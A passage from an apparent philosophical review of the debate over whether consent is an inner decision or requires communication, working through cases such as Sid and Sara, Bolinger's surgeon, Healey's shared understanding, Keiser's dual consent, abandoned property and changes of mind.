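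Tadros argues for a similar conclusion from the nature of duties. He thinks a duty's main function is to constrain a person's reasoning about what to do, so someone who lifts a duty must be trying to affect that reasoning, which she can't do without trying to communicate. Dougherty rejects this as a description of what goes on in people's minds. Ferzan sincerely believes that she can consent just by deciding. If she saw someone about to cross her lawn and couldn't reach him in time, she could decide that it was okay with her. She would then be trying to consent without trying to tell anyone. If Tadros instead means that people should be able to find out what their duties are, he should require uptake, because a failed attempt to communicate leaves the other person as ignorant as silence would. Manson's unread note faces much the same difficulty. *Knotty Promises*, the abstract of a philosophy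 paper, instead challenges Manson's account by claiming that people can promise and consent, or do something with indistinguishable effects, without intending to communicate it.

### The surgeon's gamble

Bolinger considers consent from the point of view of the person who receives it. She imagines a world in which nobody has the power to consent, and in which surgery violates a patient's rights unless he stably and autonomously desires it. Arnold asks Beth for an operation that he doesn't strictly need but that would probably improve his life. Beth would like to help, but she cares more about not violating anyone's rights. Arnold might be insincere, or he might realize halfway through that he was wrong about what he wanted. In either case Beth would have seriously wronged him, and other people could make her compensate him. Nothing Arnold says can remove this risk, because his assurances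 are only evidence of what he desires. Beth wrongs nobody by declining, so she may well decline.

The power to consent ought to solve Arnold's problem by letting him take the risk on himself. If he consents and later finds that he never really wanted the operation, Beth has not wronged him. But if consent requires an inner choice, Arnold could sign the form and say all the right words without making that choice. Beth can't tell whether he has made it, so she faces the same risk as before. Bolinger calls this problem normative opacity. It prevents well-meaning people from knowing what rights others have, and it leaves the community without a fair way to decide who should bear the burden of an innocent mistake. She compares consent with public law, which also has to be observable and reasonably stable for people to follow it.

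She proposes that communication is sufficient for consent even when there is no inner choice behind it. On her view, Arnold consents if he satisfies the correct basic account of consent, whatever that is, or if he communicates that he consents and does not cancel the communication. When he only communicates it, Beth has permission as long as her best evidence doesn't undermine what he communicated. This challenges Dougherty and Manson as well as Hurd and Alexander, since they all make consent depend partly on an intention that Beth can't observe.

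Bolinger holds that behaviour can communicate consent only if members of the community generally know what it communicates and can avoid it without undue burden. Suppose someone tells her flatmate to feel free to borrow her car for the weekend and says where the key is. She can't complain afterwards that the flatmate took it without her consent, even if she wasn't thinking about what she said. By contrast, if a nurse mistakenly hands a surgeon a consent form that appears to have a patient's signature on it, but the patient never signed, the surgeon wrongs the patient by operating. Although the surgeon had excellent evidence of consent, the patient did nothing to communicate it.

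A drawback of the proposal is that people can consent by accident. In another of Bolinger's examples, Adele wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand in a way that counts as a bid. Bolinger says the auctioneer may treat it as a bid unless he can see that she doesn't know the conventions. Dougherty considers accidental consent an unwelcome result for any theory. Bolinger is willing to accept it for bids and borrowed cars, and she thinks the limits she sets make it very unlikely for surgery or sex, where people have much stronger reasons not to consent by mistake.

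Defenders of the mental-state view can say that Beth would be blameless if Arnold turned out not to have consented. Bolinger answers that a conscientious surgeon wants to avoid wronging her patients, not merely to avoid blame. A more promising reply is that Arnold can lose his complaint without consenting. Renzo holds that someone who deliberately makes others believe she has consented forfeits the claim that her consent would have waived. This protects Beth against a lying patient, but it is less clear that it protects the flatmate against someone who spoke carelessly. Renzo thinks forfeiture covers at least some unintentional cases.

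Bolinger's argument, however, gives little reason to deny that Ruth can consent in silence. Bolinger argues that an inner choice is not necessary for consent, and says explicitly that she has not tried to show that it can't be sufficient. Beth may wrong Arnold if she mistakenly thinks he has given her permission, but she can't wrong him by failing to use a permission she doesn't know she has. Undetectable permissions can still cause harm, since a neighbour who saw Paul getting into Ruth's car might stop him when he had a right to be there, but that is a much smaller worry than Beth's.

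### What control leaves out

The defenders' argument from autonomy treats consent as a means of controlling what other people may do. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, calls this the Gate Opener Model and argues that it leaves something out. He imagines that Mary can put up a protective barrier by an act of will whenever her husband, Ted, tries to have sex with her against her wishes. She therefore has complete control over whether they have sex, and she can also decide whether Ted would wrong her by going ahead. But Ted doesn't recognise that her consent affects what he may do. Something is badly wrong with this marriage, but the problem can't be that Mary lacks control.

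Healey thinks Ted should also treat her consent as a limit on what he will consider doing, and both of them should know that he does. He compares this to friendship. Two friends might always treat each other as friends should, but their friendship would be worse if each constantly suspected the other's motives. It is better when each acts as a friend should, each believes that they both do, and each believes that the other believes it too. Healey calls this shared understanding and values it for its own sake. It matters in smaller cases too. A lock could give Dan control over whether Carla borrows a treasured book his mother gave him, but it would still matter that she asked him, and that they both knew she would not take it otherwise.

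Healey finds Bolinger's argument broadly convincing but says it concerns a different value. Beth needs assurance that she isn't violating Arnold's rights, and in principle she could get it from a third party with legal authority to permit the operation. She and Arnold would then have everything Bolinger's argument requires, but Arnold's own decision would not have guided Beth.

Healey argues from the value of shared understanding that, at least between friends and sexual partners, an act counts as consent only if both people can observe it and both know that they can. He compares it to a traffic light that two people can both see, and that each knows the other can see. If one of them controls the light, the other can follow it, and both can tell whether he does. Healey requires only conditions in which the two are likely to reach a shared understanding. Requiring them to actually reach one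 would make the permission depend once more on beliefs that nobody can observe.

Healey made a related point in a 2015 reply to Alexander. In passages that Renzo quotes, Healey argues that communicating consent matters apart from the information it conveys, and that consent can let people relate to each other as autonomous agents only if both can know whether one of them has given it. Renzo responds by imagining a device that lights up whenever someone waives a claim in her mind. Everyone is connected to it whether they like it or not, so nobody uses it to communicate. He sees no clear reason why Paul should have to wait for Ruth to say he can take her car if the light shows that she has decided to let him. Renzo concludes that communication matters because it provides evidence of her decision.

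The device is a good objection to the view that consent requires communication. It is a weaker objection to Healey's later position, which requires only something that both people can observe, because the device's light might qualify. Secret consent gives them nothing of that kind to observe. When Ruth watches Paul drive off and silently decides to let him, they share no understanding about whether he respects her decisions, and he has shown that he doesn't.

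The more serious reply is that Ted's disrespect is a separate wrong, and that it doesn't show Mary hasn't consented. She can object that Ted is inconsiderate, or that he treats her wishes as irrelevant, even when she has privately decided to have sex with him. Healey answers that Ted can avoid disrespecting her only by being guided by her consent, so her interest in not being disrespected must help to shape the rules about consent. That seems right, but the rule it supports might be a duty to ask for consent. People can have that duty even if the other person can consent without being asked.

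Dougherty argues that a permission does not come into existence just because it would be valuable, which is a general problem for arguments of this kind. He is replying to Tadros, who imagines that Brenda agrees to sex with Ahmed in a language she wrongly thinks he understands. They don't have sex, but Tadros argues that it would be valuable to both of them for her to have consented, and that this supports the claim that she did. Healey draws the opposite conclusion, that private consent doesn't count, from the value of making consent public, and he faces a similar question. He says that we can't simply infer the rules of consent from the interests it serves, and that a full defence of his publicity condition would need another paper.

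### Consent as more than one thing

Consent may not be a single thing, since an inner choice and an outward act both seem to matter. Keiser argues that people who touch or use what belongs to others can owe them two separate duties. One is a duty not to act against the other person's will, which a change in her state of mind can remove. The other is a duty not to run an unjustified risk of acting against her will, which she can remove by signalling that she is willing. Keiser calls the change in her state of mind mental consent and the signal behavioural consent, and in some situations the person acting needs both.

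This proposal responds to the defenders' standard reply, that a man who goes ahead without any sign of consent may be culpable but doesn't wrong a woman who is in fact willing. Keiser agrees that he hasn't wronged her by acting against her will. But conduct that makes someone culpable with respect to one wrong can itself be another wrong. Someone who points a partly loaded gun at another person's head and pulls the trigger, without knowing which chamber holds the bullet, wrongs that person even if the gun doesn't fire. The target can hold the shooter to account, which many philosophers take as a sign that the shooter owed the duty to the target in particular. To keep their reply, defenders of the mental-state view would have to deny that imposing such a risk wrongs the person who faces it.

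They could also admit that it wrongs her but say that this wrong has nothing to do with consent. Ferzan says something similar when she calls it disrespect. Keiser thinks this begs the question, because signalling willingness has just the features philosophers expect consent to have. Signalling is something a person does, it concerns a particular act, and it releases someone else from a duty he owes her.

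Keiser also rejects the view that consent always requires both an inner state and an outward act. Mona and Lisa are long-term partners who trust each other. Lisa sleeps through her alarm, and Mona wakes her with a kiss, which Lisa welcomes. Lisa has given no sign of willingness that morning, but their history gives Mona ample reason to think Lisa won't mind. According to Keiser, Mona does not wrong Lisa, because she neither acts against Lisa's will nor runs an unjustified risk of doing so.

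This example is also a difficulty for Keiser. The kiss is acceptable because of the evidence Mona already has, and Lisa did nothing that morning to provide it. If a person's evidence can remove the duty about risk without any act by the other person, then a signal seems to remove that duty only by adding to the evidence. Keiser criticises theories on which permissions depend on the recipient's evidence, because they give the consenter only a causal influence over what others may do. The same criticism seems to apply to her own account of behavioural consent.

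On Keiser's proposal, someone who goes ahead when a person is willing but silent does not act against her will, but he may still wrong her by taking an unjustified risk. Keiser deliberately leaves open what counts as a signal, including whether silence could. Dougherty thinks silence is usually too ambiguous. Bolinger's limits would exclude it wherever protesting is burdensome or dangerous, as it often is for someone facing an unwanted sexual advance. Keiser also does not defend a view of what the silent person's state of mind must be. For the sake of argument, she defines mental consent as not being opposed to the act, which would include someone who is indifferent and has never made a choice.

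She also doesn't say how much evidence is enough. She suggests that relative strangers will usually need some sign from each other before they have sex, and that Mona doesn't need one before kissing Lisa. Dougherty's shy couple, Sid and Sara, fall in between. Sara is willing, so Sid does not act against her will, but he may still wrong her by taking an unjustified risk. That depends on how safe it was to assume that a nervous and inexperienced person would refuse outright if she were unwilling.

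## Whether a willing but silent person is wronged

Defenders of the mental-state view think that Sid does not wrong Sara by having sex with her, because she had made up her mind to allow it. Dougherty thinks he does wrong her, because she had not told him. The same disagreement arises in cases where much less is at stake, and where the reasons on each side are easier to see.

### A neighbour on the lawn

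Ferzan based her example of the neighbour who crosses her lawn on a real person. In a podcast interview, the University of Oxford's *How to Think About Rape Like a Lawyer* (2026), she recalls that he used to cut through her yard in New Jersey and admits that she always thought he was trespassing. In her hypothetical version, she thinks it's fine for him to cross, but he may still be attempting to trespass if he doesn't care whether she minds.

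Defenders of the mental-state view therefore judge separately whether the neighbour wronged her and whether he is culpable, and he can be culpable without having wronged her.

He wrongs her in real life but not in the example, even though he does, sees and thinks exactly the same things in both. Other wrongs also depend on facts the actor can't see. When Dlugash fired into Geller's head, he could kill him only if Geller was still alive.

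Ferzan applies the same reasoning to sex. A man wakes to find the woman he slept with the night before performing oral sex on him. He thinks "this is the best alarm clock ever" and says nothing. Ferzan holds that she does not wrong him from the moment he decides to allow it. If he had woken up not wanting it but too panicked to speak or move, she would have wronged him.

The man consents only "from the point at which he decides." He decided nothing while he was asleep, so unless he had made up his mind the night before, the woman began without his consent. He can't easily change that by approving afterwards. Renzo, who also thinks people can consent in silence, argues that they can't consent to what has already happened, because nobody could have tried to respect their decision before acting. On the mental-state view, then, she may have wronged him until he woke up and was pleased.

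Ferzan argues that a person can consent to sex in the same way as to someone crossing her lawn, and that anyone who disagrees has to show why consent to sex is different in kind. Some readers will find any comparison between lawns and sex insensitive, but Ferzan grants that unwelcome penetration is far worse than trampled grass. Dougherty requires more for consent to sex than for consent to cross a lawn, but he requires some public behaviour for both, so he and Ferzan disagree about the lawn as well.

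### Sue, Sid and Tony

The published debate focuses mainly on three sexual cases. One comes from Alexander, Hurd and Westen's 2016 reply to Dougherty, who quotes it in full. Sue wants Sam to have sex with her, but she is afraid that if she lets him know, he will think she is "easy" and won't want a long-term relationship. When he makes advances, she says nothing to encourage him and resists with some force at each step. Sam carries on, and they have sex. Sue is delighted, because she got what she wanted while appearing to refuse it.

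Alexander and colleagues hold that Sam did not wrong Sue, because he did not cross her moral boundary without her consent. They accept that he was culpable if he believed there was a significant risk she was not consenting, and that the law might then punish him for attempted sexual assault.

Sue's case is a poor test of secret consent, for two reasons. First, she doesn't just stay silent but resists, and many people will want to punish a man who ignores resistance, whatever they think about silence. Second, we are told that she wants the sex, but not that she has decided to allow it. Wanting something is different from consenting to it. An addict can crave morphine but have resolved to refuse it. On Alexander's own account, Sue must also have waived her objection. She presumably has, but the reader has to assume this.

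Dougherty invented Sid and Sara to give his opponents a better case. Sara doesn't resist, and she has given up any moral complaint. The example works only if Sara is entirely passive, since a woman who kissed Sid back or helped him undress would have communicated something. This makes the case rarer than it first appears, and it makes Sid's position riskier, because a frightened person may be just as passive as a shy one.

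In the contrasting case, Teresa is unwilling to have sex with Tony and has given no sign that she is willing. Tony realises both things and has sex with her anyway. Everyone in the debate agrees that he wrongs her gravely and is fully to blame.

### Punishing the attempt

Defenders of the mental-state view still want to hold careless men responsible. Hurd considers a man who has sex with a woman who is willing and eager but has done nothing to show it. He knows there is a substantial risk that she is unwilling, and he has no good reason to take it. Some courts and theorists would convict him of reckless rape on the ground that her consent did not meet the law's standards of evidence. Hurd thinks this distorts the idea of consent to punish someone the law can already punish without doing so. In Hurd's view, the man did not rape the woman, because she was gladly choosing to have sex with him.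 He is at most guilty of "attempted reckless rape", since the law of attempts exists for culpable people who, by luck, do no wrong.

The phrase "reckless attempt" sounds like a contradiction. Attempting a crime means trying to commit it, and the law generally requires that the person intended to. Being reckless means knowingly taking a risk without intending the bad result. The man in Hurd's example isn't trying to have sex with an unwilling woman, and would probably be relieved to hear that she is willing.

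Hurd answers in a footnote by separating what someone does from the circumstances in which he does it. The man fully intends to have sex. Her unwillingness would be a circumstance, and he need only be aware that she may be unwilling. If she had been unwilling, he would have committed reckless rape, and he did everything he would have done in that case.

This makes the idea coherent, but it uses "attempt" in an unusual sense. On the jury's view of the facts, Dlugash was trying to kill a living man and failed, whereas the man in Hurd's example didn't fail at anything he was trying to do. An offence of exposing someone to an unjustified risk, like dangerous driving, would fit his conduct better. But if the law treats the risk as something he did *to her*, it comes close to Keiser's claim that he wronged her by taking it.

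How much it matters whether the crime is called rape or attempted rape depends on how a legal system punishes attempts. Ferzan thinks attempts deserve the same punishment as completed crimes. If so, a man who ignores the question of consent does not receive a lighter sentence because his partner was privately willing, and the only dispute is over what to call his crime. Ferzan thinks the name matters because it is inaccurate to call something rape when the supposed victim did not experience it as a violation of her autonomy. Where attempts are punished less, however, the man would receive a lighter sentence because of a decision he knew nothing about.

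The proposal also fails to cover someone who was sure, without good reason, that his partner was willing. Attempt liability depends on the facts as the actor believed them to be, so it covers someone who thought his partner was unwilling and, if Hurd is right, someone who knew that she might be. Suppose Sam was convinced that Sue's resistance was only for show. She consented on the facts as he believed them, so he did not attempt a crime. On the mental-state view, she did in fact consent, so he did not wrong her either. The defenders can call him negligent, but then they are blaming him for failing to draw a conclusion that would have been false, and they could not punish him for it under the law of attempts.

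### Her attitude, his belief and what she communicates

With communication set aside, the mental-state view gives a verdict for each combination of what one person has decided and what the other believes.

| | He believes she is willing | He believes she is unwilling, or knows that she may be |
|---|---|---|
| **She has decided to allow it** | No wrong, and not culpable (Sid) | No wrong, but culpable, and perhaps guilty of an attempt (Hurd's reckless man) |
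| **She has not** | Wrong, but not culpable if his belief is reasonable (the doctor who vaccinates the immigrant) | Wrong and culpable (Tony) |

The doctor is the reverse of the reckless man, since he violated the immigrant's rights without being to blame. Hurd excuses him but denies that he was justified, because she would reserve "justification" for choices we would recommend repeating if we could turn back the clock. The doctor made the best choice he could with the information he had, but we now know it was the wrong one.

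That test is awkward for Hurd when we apply it to the reckless man. If we could turn back the clock, knowing that the woman was willing, most of us would still tell him to ask her first. Hurd can reply that this advice is about avoiding culpability, or about good manners. But the advice suggests that people care about more in his conduct than whether it matched the woman's decision.

Communication adds a third factor. A person may or may not have decided to allow the act, and may or may not have communicated such a decision, so there are four possible situations. The other person may believe he is in any of the four, which makes sixteen combinations. In most of them, the mental-state view and Dougherty's view agree. Dougherty also requires an inner choice, so on both views an unwilling person is wronged, whatever she has communicated. The views disagree about someone who is willing but has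 not communicated it.

The table below gives five of the sixteen combinations. The entries for Dougherty's view are the ones that Alexander, Hurd and Westen think he must accept. In the third row, the message counts as communicating even though the man has not read it.

| The facts | What he believes | Mental-state view | Dougherty's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, and says so | Willing, and has said so | No wrong, not culpable | No wrong, not culpable |
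| Willing, but silent (Sara) | Willing, but silent | No wrong, not culpable | Wrong and culpable |
| Willing, and has sent a message he hasn't seen | Willing, but silent | No wrong, not culpable | No wrong, but guilty of an attempt |
| Unwilling, but involuntarily blurts out "yes" | Willing, and has said so | Wrong, not culpable | Wrong, not culpable |
| Unwilling and silent (Teresa) | Unwilling and silent | Wrong and culpable | Wrong and culpable |

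Alexander and colleagues consider the third row perhaps even worse for Dougherty than the second. The woman is willing and has said so, and the man rightly believes that she is willing but thinks she has not said so. On Dougherty's view, he is guilty of attempting to have sex without consent. Dougherty is reasonably untroubled by this, because if consent must be communicated and the man thinks it has not been, he thinks he is going ahead without consent. The result seems absurd only to someone who already thinks communication is unnecessary.

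### Whether Dougherty must treat Sid like Tony

The second row is more serious. Sid and Tony both receive the entry "wrong and culpable" in the column for Dougherty's view, because each knowingly has sex with a woman who has not communicated consent. Alexander and colleagues conclude that Dougherty must regard a man like Sid as just as culpable as a man like Tony, which they call "a quite problematic conclusion". They are right that it would be, since a moral theory should distinguish a shy young man with a willing partner from a rapist, and it is even more important that a criminal code does so.

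Dougherty replies that an act is either impermissible or not, but how bad it is comes in degrees. If Bert steals a pear and Ernie murders an innocent person, both act impermissibly, but they are not equally bad. Dougherty says that Sid and Tony differ in the same way. Both have sex with someone who has not consented, but Tony also acts against her will, which is much worse. "Impermissible" here means that the act violates the other person's right, not merely that the actor is to blame.

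Dougherty thinks the criminal law could reflect this difference in two ways. It could punish only Tony, on the ground that Sid's conduct, like most broken promises, is wrong but not wrong enough to be a crime. Or it could define two offences, sex without mental consent and sex without behavioural consent, with heavier sentences for the first. He doesn't choose between these proposals because he thinks legislation should not be based on philosophy alone.

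Smith offers a different reply on Dougherty's behalf, based on the men's states of mind rather than their acts. Legal systems have long recognised degrees of culpability. Classical Roman law distinguished evil intent from negligence, and the American Model Penal Code distinguishes four levels, from acting purposely down to acting negligently. Sid believes Sara is willing, while Tony knows Teresa is not. Dougherty thinks an inner choice is necessary for consent, so he can say this difference makes Tony more culpable.

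The two replies usually give the same result, but they differ for Hurd's reckless man, or for someone who feels certain that his partner is unwilling when she is willing. His act is no worse than Sid's, because it doesn't go against her will, but his state of mind is as bad as Tony's. Dougherty can only say that the man did the lesser wrong while attempting the greater one. Dougherty therefore needs the idea of an attempt almost as much as Hurd and Ferzan do, and can't fault them for relying on it.

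The objection does not show that Dougherty's view is incoherent or monstrous. But the reply shows only that someone who already thinks Sid acts impermissibly can call this a minor wrong. It gives no reason to think that he acts impermissibly. Dougherty ranks Tony's act as much worse because this fits the obvious moral difference between the cases. Defenders of the mental-state view can explain this difference more simply by saying that Tony wronged someone and Sid did not.

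Their explanation may be too simple. On their view, Sid did not violate Sara's rights, and since he correctly believed that she was willing, he is not to blame either, unless he was negligent. Any unease about Sid would then need another explanation. Dougherty's view at least allows for a minor wrong.

### What the reply concedes

Dougherty concedes that if the absence of communication makes Sid's act only a little wrong, as he claims in his reply, it can't be what makes the most serious sexual offences so serious. He says everyone can agree that those offences occur only when the victim has not given mental consent.

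Dougherty points out that this concession has consequences for public campaigns. A university might tell its students both that consent is affirmative consent, meaning consent that someone's behaviour clearly indicates, and that sex without consent is rape. Together, these slogans imply that Sid raped Sara. If "rape" means sex against someone's will, the slogans cannot both be true on a single meaning of "consent", because the first requires the behavioural meaning and the second the mental one.

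Ferzan would think that the concession is also enough to support the mental-state view. She asks whether the main wrong in rape is the disrespect of proceeding without asking or the crossing of a boundary without the other person's willingness, and she clearly thinks it is the second. If willingness distinguishes sex from rape, one might conclude that consent is willingness.

Bolinger warns against inferring what consent must be from what rape violates that consensual sex does not, as legal theorists often do. Rape may violate more rights than merely non-consensual sex does. She compares this to theft. Taking someone's property without consent is always theft, but how badly it wrongs the owner depends on what the thief took, whether the owner still feels safe, and whether the loss destroys her retirement plans. It would be a mistake to work out what a gift is by assuming that it protects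 all of those interests.

The warning protects Dougherty's position, since one can hold both that acting against someone's will is the gravest part of the wrong of rape and that a person keeps her right until she has said something. But the concession leaves him less to defend, because in a case like Sara's, her inner choice has already removed nearly everything that would have made the act terrible. The remaining dispute is over the small wrong that Dougherty believes Sid still does her. He must explain why that wrong is a matter of consent rather than of something else, such as carelessness or disrespect.

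### Disrespect as a wrong of its own

Ferzan said in the University of Oxford interview that the greatest challenge to her view is mistakes by the other person. She admits that the view may not protect victims well if mistakes are likely, and that it implies people may not be wronging you even "when they are being disrespectful".

One remedy is to say that disrespect also wrongs a person, independently of whether it violates her consent. In her 2016 article, Ferzan is wary of this. In her variation on the case of the man who wakes up pleased, the woman was acting on a dare and did not believe that he was awake, much less willing. The woman disrespects him, but Ferzan questions whether this is comparable to the wrongs that sexual assault laws are meant to address. She also asks whether, if disrespect during sex is a wrong, a person commits the same wrong by fantasising about someone else.

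The last question is fairly easy to answer, because someone who fantasises is not ignoring her partner's right to decide who touches him, whereas the woman acting on a dare is. One can therefore define the disrespect narrowly, as touching or using what is another person's to control without caring whether she agrees. The reckless man and the indifferent neighbour both do this. A defender of the mental-state view can say that they wrong the other person through this disrespect, without violating the right she waived.

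Renzo thinks the problem goes beyond disrespect. He accepts that the father watching the security camera consents when he silently decides to let his son take the money, but he calls this consent defective. We normally use consent to guide what other people do, and here the father changes his mind to fit what his son is about to do anyway. Renzo compares him to a general who sees that his soldiers are about to charge without orders and hastily gives the order to save face. The order is binding, but something has gone wrong between the general and his troops. Renzo argues that defective consent still waives the father's claim that his son not take the money, but leaves what he calls a moral remainder. The son should perhaps apologise, make amends or at least explain himself, although the father can't demand this as his right.

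Traditional defenders of the mental-state view would say the son should apologise because he is culpable. Renzo replies by supposing that the son needs the money to prevent an impending tragedy. In that case, the son is not culpable at all, and may even have a duty to take the money. Renzo thinks the son still owes his father something, such as an explanation.

The son probably does owe his father something, but it isn't clear that this is because the father's consent was defective. Someone who uses another person's money in an emergency, without knowing whether the owner agrees, ought to tell him afterwards simply because he would want to know where his money went. In the original version of the case, Renzo already says that the son wrongs his father by disrespecting him, which would be enough to explain an apology. The idea of a remainder adds most when nobody is at fault or disrespectful,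 but those are also the cases in which it's hardest to be sure that anything is owed.

Appealing to disrespect or to a remainder doesn't clearly settle whether Sid wrongs Sara. He isn't indifferent to what she wants, since he intends to have sex only if she intends to as well. For Renzo, full consent also requires that Sid be responding to signs of her actual decision. He takes her failure to refuse as such a sign. If she would have refused had she been unwilling, he was in a way responding to her decision. If she would have frozen instead, her silence was no evidence of her decision, and he was merely lucky. So whether her consent was defective depends on what she would have done had she been unwilling, and Dougherty describes only what Sid assumed she would do.

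### Cases on which people disagree

Readers will disagree about whether Sid wrongs Sara, and many on each side will feel sure. Dougherty observes that philosophers have been discussing cases like this since the 1990s, and have reported opposite reactions to similar cases and even to the same one. He thinks another case is unlikely to advance the debate. Bolinger calls such intuitions "murky at best" and notes that they often follow a person's theory.

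The question is harder to settle because some of the examples are badly constructed. Besides the case of Sue and Sam, the 2016 reply describes Jane, who wants Jim at her pool party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken tells Jim that he isn't welcome, and Jim comes anyway. Readers may well agree that Jim had Jane's consent, but as Dougherty says, Jane expressed her decision when she spoke to Ken. The case is evidence against requiring that the message reach Jim, but it doesn't show that Jane could have consented by keeping quiet.

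The judgments that nearly everyone shares, such as that Tony is far worse than Sid, fit both views once Dougherty has distinguished permissibility from badness. It might help to consider a case without the actor's carelessness and disrespect, the features people react to most strongly. Suppose Ruth has decided that Paul may have her car but hasn't told anyone. Her brother, who doesn't know this, convinces Paul that she has agreed, and Paul drives the car to the airport. Paul had excellent evidence that Ruth had agreed and showed her no disrespect, so the only thing missing is her communication of the decision.

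On Dougherty's view, Paul has still violated Ruth's right. If so, he seems to owe her whatever a person owes for innocently using someone else's property without consent, perhaps even payment for the use of the car. But Ruth had decided to lend it to him for nothing, so it is hard to believe she could fairly ask for payment. The example gives the mental-state view some support, at least for the use of cars.

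The same test is less decisive for cases involving bodies. Suppose the surgeon in Bolinger's example operates relying on a mistaken consent form, and the patient had already decided to have the operation but had not yet told anyone. He is blameless, and she cannot complain that he acted against her will, but she might still say that it was up to her to tell him when to begin. A defender of the view that consent is a state of mind can reply that she had decided to have the operation but not to let him start before she spoke, so she had not yet consented to what he did. If she had also decided to let him start before she spoke, her complaint is much weaker, though some people will still think she has one.

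## Private decisions nobody hears: abandoned property, changes of mind and insincere words

If a private decision can release a neighbour or a lover from a duty, private decisions should be able to change people's rights in other situations too. Alexander and Ferzan think they can, and their main example is how people give up things they own.

### The lawn mower and the bicycle

In an example of Alexander's that Dougherty quotes, Jane is tired of her unreliable lawn mower, so she leaves it in her driveway and intends never to claim it again. Alexander holds that the mower then belongs to nobody. Jim doesn't steal it if he takes it, and he becomes its owner if he intends to keep it. If Jane often leaves the mower out and Jim assumes it is still hers, he is guilty of attempted theft but not of theft. Alexander concludes that abandoning something is a state of mind, which outward acts can only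 signify, and he thinks the same is true of consent.

Ferzan gives the example of a bicycle whose owner decides to leave it unclaimed. In her view, that decision is enough to give up the owner's rights, whatever the owner says or does. She first uses the example to show only that someone could exercise a normative power without communicating. She then argues that life would be burdensome if people couldn't give up things they no longer wanted, and lonely if they couldn't let anyone touch them or their belongings. She thinks the powers to abandon property and to consent both serve autonomy, and that a decision is enough to exercise either.

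American law requires an act of relinquishment as well as an intention to abandon. Ferzan thinks it requires the act for evidential reasons, because courts can't see intentions, and not because the act is part of what abandonment is. Dougherty calls this reading tendentious. He thinks the simpler explanation is that the law treats the act as part of abandonment.

The lawn mower example also proves less than Alexander needs. Jane puts the mower where passers-by can take it, so someone who thinks abandonment requires an outward act can say that she performed one. Alexander could answer that she does the same on days when she means to keep the mower, but that shows only that the intention is necessary, and he needs it to be sufficient. The bicycle example is a better test because Ferzan says explicitly that the owner need not do anything. Her only argument for this is the appeal to autonomy,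 which Dougherty uses to argue against her.

### Harriet's scarf

In Dougherty's example, Ian messages Harriet to say that she left her scarf at his party. She doesn't reply. She decides that the scarf isn't worth the journey and that she will abandon it. Later she thinks she is being lazy and messages Ian to arrange a time to pick it up.

Dougherty thinks that Harriet is now claiming her own property, not asking Ian for a present. Abandonment is final, and a former owner has no special claim to what she has given up. If Harriet's decision had been enough to abandon the scarf, changing her mind wouldn't have made it hers again. Dougherty concludes that the decision wasn't enough. He compares her to someone who has decided to make a promise but hasn't yet made it, and can still change their mind.

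A defender might say that Harriet never abandoned the scarf. People who can't be bothered to collect something have often decided only to leave it for now, whereas Jane intended never to claim her mower again. But suppose Harriet was as resolute as Jane for an afternoon. It would still be strange if Ian could keep the scarf because of a private decision she made at three o'clock and reversed by five.

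So a purely mental power of abandonment would leave Harriet less free in one respect, since it would hold her to a decision she had told nobody about. Requiring some outward sign burdens her very little by comparison. The scarf is at Ian's, so it isn't in her way, and she needn't announce that she has given it up. Dougherty looks at everything an owner does and fails to do. If she leaves something unclaimed for so long that she could reasonably have been expected to claim it, he counts the omission as a sign of abandonment.

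This is a good argument against Alexander and Ferzan's account of abandonment, but it doesn't apply to consent, because it depends on abandonment being final and consent can usually be withdrawn. Suppose Harriet keeps ownership of the scarf but silently decides that Ian may do what he likes with it. If he gives it to a charity shop that afternoon, she has little to complain about. If he still has it when she changes her mind, she can have it back. Silent consent therefore wouldn't bind her to her decision as silent abandonment would. But this reply relies on a difference between consent and abandonment, which is a problem for the defenders because they wanted the similarity between the two to support their view.

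Dougherty also doubts more generally that we can learn about consent from property, because the rules of property may depend on convention. Someone who picks berries from a thorny bush may deserve to keep them in any society. It is much harder to believe that something other than a society's rules settles who inherits when a person dies without a will. Abandonment seems more like inheritance than like picking berries. The property scholar Eduardo Peñalver, whom Ferzan cites in support, describes a complicated doctrine that treats land differently from movable goods and depends partly on which rules would be efficient. If abandonment is a matter of convention, then each society's conventions determine whether it requires an outward act, and in ours the law requires one.

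Consent to the use of property might be conventional too. Dougherty suggests that one might have to consult the statutes to learn whether a landowner must do something before strangers may roam over her land. Few people think that rights over their own bodies vary with the law in this way, although he acknowledges that some philosophers do. If most people are right, opponents of the mental-state view can answer Ferzan's challenge to explain why consent to sex differs in kind from consent to cross a lawn. They could even accept her verdict about the lawn and deny that anything follows about sex. Dougherty's comparison with promising calls for the same caution, because philosophers since Hume have argued that promises also rest on convention.

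In *Permissive consent*, Manson objects to the analogy on different grounds. He imagines a woman who has left her bag at an airport and decides that she can't be bothered to go back for it. He is willing to suppose that anyone who then takes it does not wrong her. But she has given up her right to the bag in general, whereas someone who consents makes an exception for certain people and certain acts. If the owner of a motorbike lets one friend ride it, anyone else who takes it still wrongs the owner, and so does the friend if she takes the owner's cutlery.

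Manson is right about the difference, but it isn't obvious why it should matter. A woman who gives up her right to the bag against everybody also gives it up against the man who takes it. If she can do that silently, it seems she should also be able to do the smaller thing silently and let one man use it. Manson's answer depends on his view that a person who consents seeks a particular person's recognition, while someone who abandons a bag addresses nobody. Those who reject that view have no reason to accept the objection. The contrast also isn't always sharp, because a landowner can decide to let anyone cross her field.

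### A change of mind, minute by minute

Suppose Ruth lends Paul her car to collect a parcel. On the mental-state view, his permission to drive it comes from her decision, so it should end when she changes her mind. While he is out, she takes a long bath, with her phone in another room, and can't decide whether to let him keep using it.

| Time | What happens | Paul's position on the mental-state view |
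|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Ruth says yes and means it | Free to take the car |
| 9:05 | Paul drives off | Wrongs nobody |
| 9:20 | Ruth remembers how fast he drives and decides against it | Wrongs her, but is not culpable |
| 9:30 | She remembers the favours he has done her and relents | Free to drive again |
| 9:40 | She hears a siren and decides against it once more | Wrongs her again, but is not culpable |
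| 9:50 | Paul returns the keys and thanks her | Has wronged her for twenty minutes |

The figure of twenty minutes is slightly unfair. If Ruth had phoned Paul at 9:20, she could not reasonably have expected him to stop using the car at once. The duty she revives is better understood as requiring him to bring the car back as soon as he safely can. By 9:40 he was already on his way home, so he was fulfilling that duty. His only mistake was to keep driving towards the parcel between 9:20 and 9:30 instead of turning round.

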